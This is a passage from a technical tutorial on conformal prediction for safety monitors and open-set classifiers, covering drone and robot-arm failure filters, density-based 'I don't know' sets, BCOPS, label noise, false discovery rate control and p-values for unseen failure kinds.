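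In a further test, the drone acted on its alerts. Forbidding it to enter the danger zone cut collisions only from 52% to 32%, because it took new routes and crashed near the corners of obstacles, where there were no unsafe examples. These new crashes were not exchangeable with the old ones. Collisions fell to 14% when the drone flew as before until its planned path entered the zone, then steered towards a recorded safe flight. With α = 0.10, missed alerts should lead to crashes in at most 5.2% of runs (10% of the original 52%), so some of the crashes in this 50-run test probably came after an alert.

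### Treating novel states as failures

A danger zone drawn around known failures does not cover unfamiliar ones. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) presents a method for keeping a robot away from both. A world model predicts the result of each action, and a *safety filter* overrides the action if it would bring the robot too close to failure. However, a world model can wrongly predict a safe outcome for a situation absent from its training data. In one example, a simulated car drove into a hazard of this kind, and the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place.

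Seo and colleagues train several networks to predict the next state and treat strong disagreement among them as a sign of novelty. Their filter counts a state as a failure if either it resembles a known failure or the disagreement exceeds a threshold. Conformal prediction sets this threshold from held-out runs of familiar kinds, using one score per run. This guarantees that in most new runs of these kinds, the filter will flag only a small share of steps as novel.

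Familiar steps rarely get flagged, but Seo and colleagues are wrong to infer from this that a flagged step is reliably novel. If novel steps are rarer than flagged familiar ones, most flagged steps will be familiar, as with the label "novel" in the round of 1,000 gauge readings. The calibration also doesn't limit missed failures of either kind, and Seo and colleagues say that the filter as a whole has no formal safety guarantee.

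In the largest test, a simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, from 1,000 different starting positions.

| What the filter avoids | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (no filter) | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| known failures | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| anything unlike a success | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| known failures and novel states | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

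When the filter avoided novel states as well as known failures, failures fell from 30% to 20%, but most of the runs that no longer failed ended unfinished rather than in success. The filter also intervened about five times as often. A cruder measure of novelty, which also reacts to ordinary randomness, cut failures to 18% but left 28% of runs unfinished.

With the two classes merged, the robot can respond only by staying away. The gauge robot could zoom in when a picture was novel and come back later when the needle was hidden, but this filter treats an unfamiliar, harmless arrangement of blocks like a falling tower. An operator who sees only the override can't tell whether the robot needs more training data or has avoided a real hazard. The system could record whether resemblance to known failures or disagreement caused each override, since it calculates the two separately before combining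 them.

### Failures missing from the calibration set

A type of failure may be missing from the calibration set because it is rare. If it makes up 2% of all failures, there is a 60% chance that 25 recorded failures include no examples of it. As with the wide-angle gauge views, a monitor could miss this type every time and still meet a 5% limit on missed failures.

The limit fails when conditions change and bring in a type that calibration could not have sampled. Let w be the share of the new type among all failures. If the monitor misses all of them, the total share missed can reach

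(1 − w)α + w.

With α = 0.05 and w = 0.10, that is 14.5%. If half of all failures are of the new type, it is 52.5%. The recorded failures give no information about w, because they date from before the change.

Feldman and colleagues tested this by recording crashes only from flights that began in one half of a room. As more test flights began in the other half, where the drone met different obstacles, the share of missed failures rose sharply from the 5% target. When a quarter of the recorded crashes came from the other half, the share stayed near 5% regardless of how many test flights began in each half.

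Whether a monitor catches a new type of hazard depends on its score. Luo and colleagues' system could warn about a kind of vehicle absent from its calibration set if the simulator predicts a small gap. A score based on distance from known failures tends to miss an unfamiliar hazard, which is far from all of them and so appears safe. Feldman and colleagues also tried distance from the nearest safe state, which should be large near an unfamiliar hazard. This score raised many false alarms because harmless new starting points were often far from any recorded safe flight.

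## Classifiers that return no label for a novel input

The two-threshold monitor labels an input novel when its prediction set is empty, and classifiers with many classes can use the same rule. Calibration limits errors only on the known classes, so how often novel inputs get empty sets depends mostly on the score.

Most classifiers score a label by its *class probability*, the probability of the label given the input, so they can label a strange input confidently. A *class density* instead measures how common similar inputs are within a class, and it can be low for every class at once.

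### The same measurement under two scores

Suppose a robot reduces each picture to one number. The number follows a bell curve centred at 0 for successes and at 4 for known failures, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The two classes are equally common, and the engineer has enough examples to set an error level of 1% for each class almost exactly.

The probability of a known failure at measurement x is 1/(1 + e^(8 − 4x)). With scores based on this probability, the monitor accepts "success" for measurements up to 2.33 and "known failure" for measurements from 1.67 upwards. If it uses each class's density as the score instead, it accepts a label only for measurements within 2.58 of that class's centre.

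| Measurement | Probability of known failure | Set from class probabilities | Set from class densities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2% | {success} | {success} |
| 2 | 50% | {success, known failure} | {success, known failure} |
| 5 | 99.999% | {known failure} | {known failure} |
| 12 | almost 100% | {known failure} | empty |

A measurement of 12 is 8 standard deviations from the centre of the known failures and 12 from the centre of the successes, so neither class plausibly produced it. But it is still far more likely under the known failures than under the successes, so the "known failure" label gets almost all of the probability. Conformal prediction based on class probabilities never returns an empty set of labels at this error level, because the ranges of measurements accepted for the two labels together cover the whole line.

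At an error level of 10%, class probabilities give empty sets only for measurements between 1.28 and 2.72, where the two classes meet. A measurement of 12 is still labelled a known failure. *Cautious Deep Learning* (Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman, 2019) describes the same problem for any number of classes. The input most likely to get an empty set is one with equal probabilities for all classes, even though the sensible answer would be to return every label.

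### Novel spectra that get one label

In *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet*, Sasli, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier's probability score on novel inputs from astronomy. The classifier sorts spectra, which record an object's brightness at each wavelength, into seven known classes, including several kinds of supernova. The novel inputs were 289 spectra from 11 rare kinds of object that the classifier had not trained on.

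At α = 0.10, 77.5% of the novel spectra and 89% of the known ones got exactly one label, so a single label is only weak evidence that a spectrum belongs to a known class. For the novel spectra, that label was necessarily wrong. At α = 0.05, the sets grew to an average of 1.82 labels for novel spectra and 1.37 for known ones. At α = 0.20, 40% of the novel spectra got an empty set.

A label enters the set if its probability reaches a cut-off. A higher error level (α) raises that cut-off, so more novel spectra get an empty set, but more known spectra do too. At α = 0.20, the set omits the true label for about 20% of known spectra. The classifier's top choice is wrong for about 13% of known spectra, so for at least 7% the top choice must be right but below the cut-off, which leaves the set empty.

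Sasli and colleagues call an empty set a strong sign that the object belongs to no known class. How strong a sign it is depends on how common novel objects are. If 1% of 10,000 spectra were novel, about 40 novel spectra and roughly 700 to 2,000 known ones would get an empty set. Only 2% to 5% of the empty sets would come from novel objects.

A classifier can give a novel input a confident label, as happened with blazars, which are galaxies with a bright jet pointing towards Earth. Their spectra are smooth and blue, much like those of cataclysmic variables, a known class of flaring double stars. The classifier labelled 10 of 11 blazar spectra as cataclysmic variables, with an average probability of 79%. For one blazar, six separately trained networks gave the same wrong label, so checking for disagreement between them would not have revealed the error either.

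For these cases, the system has a separate anomaly detector that combines 16 measures of strangeness. It caught 82% of the 289 rare spectra at a false-alarm rate of 1%. But Sasli and colleagues had trained it on other spectra of the same rare kinds, so those kinds were no longer novel to it. Simpler detectors, which averaged groups of the same measures and used no rare examples, caught between 8% and 30%. That range probably better indicates how well the system would detect a kind of object that nobody has recorded.

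They also describe one minus the conformal p-value as the probability that a label is wrong, but a p-value only measures how strange an input looks for a class.

### Cautious Deep Learning

In a paper first posted in 2018, Hechtlinger and colleagues built the density version for image classifiers. Statisticians had already used density regions as prediction sets, but earlier work on classification, including that of Sadinle and colleagues, tried to avoid empty sets. Hechtlinger and colleagues wanted empty sets so that the classifier could answer "I don't know".

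Their method treats each class separately.

1. Pass the images of one class through a pretrained network without its last layer, which turns each image into 2,048 numbers.
2. Use some of these images to estimate the class density, which is high where the examples lie close together.
3. Calibrate the cut-off on the held-out images of the class as usual, with a low density counting as strange.

An engineer who discovers a new kind of failure can add it as a class without retraining the other classes. Hechtlinger and colleagues claim coverage of at least 1 − α for every sample size. But the cut-off printed in their paper is the plain quantile, so average coverage for a class with n held-out images can fall short of this by up to 1/(n + 1).

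The method was tested on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and compared with an ordinary classifier on images from outside those classes.

| Images | Error level | Density method | Ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 images of random noise | 1% | all empty | "kite" on top, with an average probability of 8% |
| 11 paintings by Jackson Pollock | 50% | all empty | one label above 50% for 7 of the 11 |
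| a photograph of a boxing match | 55% | empty | "volleyball", 38% |

The noise test is easy, because a simple cutoff on the ordinary classifier's probability would have rejected those images too. The paintings are better evidence, but at an error level of 50%, half of the members of a class fail that class's threshold. About 25% of ordinary ImageNet photographs also got an empty set at that level, even though the average set held 2.7 labels. Because there were only 11 paintings, the true detection rate for such images could be as low as 74%.

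Hechtlinger and colleagues also tested their method on photographs that an attacker had altered to make a network return a chosen wrong label. At an error level of 50%, the prediction set included that label for 1.5% of the photographs under one attack and 9.5% under another. The set usually lacked the true label as well, so the method gave no useful answer for most of these photographs.

A last test changed the photographs of the known classes. A network that told men from women was 96% accurate on one collection of celebrity photographs but only 58% accurate on a second collection with more varied poses. With density sets, an engineer could choose between more empty sets and more two-label sets on the second collection. But the coverage guarantee no longer applied, because the new photographs were not exchangeable with the old ones.

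### When densities miss novel inputs

A density can miss novel inputs when most measurements are irrelevant. Guan and Tibshirani (2019), in *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems*, simulated inputs with ten measurements each. Two known classes differed only in the first measurement. The novel inputs resembled class 1, except that their second measurement was 3 standard deviations higher. The table compares three scores at an error level of 5%.

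| Score | Novel inputs with an empty set | Known inputs with only the right label |
|---|---|---|
| Class probability | 20% | 94% |
| Class density | 46% | 57% |
| BCOPS | 84% | 95% |

The results in the middle row follow from the size of the class regions. Each of the ten measurements adds random distance from the centre of the class, so a region that holds 95% of class 1 must extend about 4.3 standard deviations in every direction. The novel inputs are centred only 3 standard deviations from the centre of class 1, so about half of them fall inside the region. If the monitor used only the second measurement, the 95% region would extend 1.96 standard deviations and exclude about 85% of the novel inputs. Much of class 2 also falls inside the region for class 1, which is why so few known inputs get a single correct label.

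Class probabilities can reject novel inputs better than densities do. Guan and Tibshirani trained classifiers on the handwritten digits 0 to 5 and tested them on all ten digits. Class probabilities were better at rejecting the digits 6 to 9, apparently because the features that separate the known digits also help to recognise unknown ones. An engineer can't tell which score will do better on novel inputs that nobody has collected.

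### Learning from the unlabelled batch

BCOPS (balanced and conformal optimized prediction sets) did best in both tests because it analyzes the inputs it has to classify before labeling any of them. Guan and Tibshirani assume that these inputs arrive as an unlabeled batch.

1. Split both the labelled examples and the batch into two halves.
2. For each known class, train a classifier on the first halves to tell labelled members of the class from items in the batch.
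3. Use this classifier's output as the score in the second halves. Calibrate it on the labelled members of the class, then test each batch item against the threshold.
4. Swap the halves and repeat, so that every batch item gets a prediction set.

An item gets an empty set if, for every class, it looks too much like the rest of the batch and too little like the class. Suppose 200 of 1,000 pictures in the batch have glare and no labelled picture does. The classifiers will learn that glare marks a picture as coming from the batch, and they won't use measurements that don't help separate the batch from the labelled pictures.

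The method assumes that inputs from each known class have the same distribution in the batch as in the labelled data. The mix of classes may change, and the batch may also contain inputs from outside the known classes. Under this assumption, the prediction set for an input from any known class includes the true label with probability at least 1 − α. The method doesn't guarantee what share of novel inputs will get an empty set.

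An engineer can estimate the share of novel inputs in a batch by adding Guan and Tibshirani's assumption that novel inputs never fall among the most typical members of a known class. If one region holds 80% of the labelled successes and no inputs from any other class, and 36% of the batch falls in it, then successes make up 0.36/0.80 = 45% of the batch. Adding up the shares of all the known classes gives the total share of known inputs, and the rest must be novel.

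Suppose a batch of 1,000 has an estimated 900 known inputs and 100 novel ones, and 4% of known inputs normally get an empty set. If 116 sets are empty, about 36 belong to known inputs and 80 to novel ones, so the monitor has flagged about 80% of the novel inputs. Among the 884 inputs with at least one label, about 20 are novel, or 2.3%. The jammed gauges described earlier would make this estimate wrong, because they look exactly like typical successes and would count as known.

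The simulated batch also made the task easier, since a third of it was novel. In a round of 1,000 gauge readings with 10 novel ones, the classifiers would have only five novel examples in each half to learn from. The robot would also have to finish the round, or reuse pictures from earlier rounds, before labeling anything.

### Wrong labels in the training data

BCOPS also depends on correct labels. Barreto de Farias and de Castro (2025), in *Effects of label noise on the classification of outlier observations*, repeated Guan and Tibshirani's simulation after replacing some of the labels with random ones. They also tested BCOPS on ten simulated classes and on the handwritten digits.

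In the two-class simulation, coverage stayed stable until about 40% of the labels were noisy. In the other two tests, average coverage almost never fell below the 95% target. But in all three tests, the share of novel inputs with an empty set dropped sharply as label noise rose from 0 to 10%, so an engineer who checked only coverage would not notice the problem.

The error level probably explains why so little noise has such an effect. With 10% noise and two classes, between 5% and 10% of the examples labelled class 1 really belong to class 2. (The printed formula sometimes redraws the original label, which gives 5%, but the paper's explanation of its results implies that the label always changes, which gives 10%.) An error level of 5% leaves only 5% of the calibration examples above the threshold. If the mislabelled examples are the strangest ones, they make up that 5%, and the threshold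 rises to at least the level of the strangest genuine members of the class. Most novel inputs can then fall below the threshold and receive a label.

The share of novel inputs that BCOPS caught rose again at higher noise levels, probably because nearly random labels make every "class" the same mixture of all the known classes. BCOPS can still tell this mixture from novel inputs, but the labels it returns mean little. Barreto de Farias and de Castro studied only random errors. A technician who regularly mistakes one kind of failure for another would produce a different pattern.

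### Limiting the share of false alarms in a batch

A batch also makes it possible to limit the share of alarms that are false. In the earlier round of 1,000 readings, 94 of the 151 alarms were false. The expected value of this share is called the *false discovery rate*, and Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a procedure to control it in 1995.

The engineer calibrates on successes and computes a conformal p-value for each of the m inputs in the batch. The engineer then sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest r for which the r-th p-value is at most q × r/m, where q is the target. The monitor flags the r inputs with the smallest p-values, or none if no r qualifies.

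Suppose a batch of ten inputs has the p-values 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.21, and five larger ones. With q = 0.10, the limits for the first five are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The third p-value is the last one within its limit, so the monitor flags three inputs. An ordinary threshold at α = 0.10 would flag four.

The procedure assumes that successes in the batch and in the calibration set are independent draws from the same distribution. The other inputs can be anything. Under this assumption, at most a share q of the flagged inputs are successes, on average over batches and calibration sets. The p-values depend on each other because they share one calibration set, but the limit still holds under this kind of dependence. The procedure doesn't limit how many failures or novel inputs it misses.

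It also needs many calibration examples. With 45 successes, as in Ho and colleagues' study, the smallest possible p-value is 1/46. In a batch of 1,000 with q = 0.10, the monitor could raise an alarm only if at least 218 readings were stranger than all 45 calibration successes. The round has only 60 real problems, and about 20 successes would reach the smallest p-value by chance, so the monitor would almost certainly raise no alarm.

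With 999 calibration successes, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. If all 60 problems were stranger than every calibration success, the monitor would raise about 66 alarms, about 6 of them false. The engineer could apply the limit to the label "novel" instead of to all alarms by calibrating one score on successes and known failures together, provided the batch has the same mix of the two as the calibration data.

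A similar correction exists for the labels themselves. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (Solomon, Roquain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a clinic that reports a result only when the prediction set clearly indicates "healthy" or "sick" and sends everyone else for more tests. Errors concentrate among the patients who get a clear answer, as in the earlier calculation for single labels.

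One procedure first uses the Benjamini–Hochberg rule to choose which patients get an answer. It then builds their prediction sets at a stricter error level, multiplying α by the share of patients chosen. If it chooses 60 of 100 patients at α = 0.10, it builds their sets at 0.06. The expected share of wrong sets among those reported is then at most 10%.

Solomon and colleagues jointly choose which patients get a prediction and which diagnoses it includes, by weighing the value of a precise answer against a penalty for errors. Suppose a model gives three diagnoses probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Their method reports only the first diagnosis if the penalty is small, the first two if it is larger, and none if it is very large. Calibration sets the penalty to keep errors within the limit.

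Both procedures assume that every patient has one of the known diagnoses and comes from the same population as the calibration data. A patient with any other disease could still get a clear but wrong answer.

### A p-value for a kind never seen before

Some inputs are new only because their kind is rare. If a plant has recorded 200 failures, the next one may be of a kind that was always possible but hasn't yet occurred. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) develops a test for this case. The test assumes that the new example is exchangeable with the recorded ones, even if it is of a kind not yet seen.

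The test counts the kinds that have occurred exactly once. If there are M₁ of them among n examples, the p-value for the hypothesis "the next example is of a new kind" is

p = (M₁ + 1)/(n + 1).

With 9 kinds seen exactly once among 200 failures, p = 10/201, or just under 5%. This is almost the same as the Good–Turing estimate of 4.5%, which the statistician I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's and published in 1953. It estimates the chance that the next animal in a survey belongs to a new species as M₁/n, where M₁ is the number of species seen exactly once and n is the number of animals seen so far.

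The proof is another version of the rank argument. If the next failure is of a new kind, the 201 failures include ten that are each the only one of their kind, and the newest is one of those ten. All orders of the 201 failures are equally likely, so the chance that the last is one of the ten is 10/201.

Pictures or sensor data can make the test more powerful. Xie and colleagues train a score on the kinds of failure recorded at least twice, so that a high score means a failure resembles the common kinds. They then replace M₁ with the number of one-off failures that score at least as high as the new one. If only two of the nine do, the p-value falls to 3/201, or 1.5%, which is stronger evidence that the new failure is of a familiar kind.

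The classifier adds a "joker", meaning "some kind not seen before", to the prediction set when this p-value is above a chosen level. A second test can remove the known labels and leave only the joker. The engineer divides the total error level α among the two tests and the ordinary prediction set. The final set then contains the true label, or the joker if the kind is new, with probability at least 1 − α.

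This limits missed novelty, but only as a share of all inputs. In the example, new kinds make up about 4.5% of failures. If the engineer sets the first test's error level at 5%, the simple p-value of just under 5% always removes the joker, so the classifier would miss every new kind and still meet its guarantee. At a level of 1%, up to one failure in 100 could be of a new kind and not get the joker, which is more than a fifth of all failures of new kinds.

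Xie and colleagues tested the method on photographs of 2,000 celebrities, using 2,000 to 6,000 labelled photographs and a target coverage of 80%. Ordinary prediction sets fell short of the target when there were few labelled photographs, because many test photographs showed people who weren't in the labelled ones. The sets with a joker met the target at every sample size, even though the researchers used the data to choose how to divide α, which the proof doesn't allow.

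This guarantee, like the limits on missed failures, doesn't cover novelty caused by a change in conditions, such as glare from lamps installed after the last recording.
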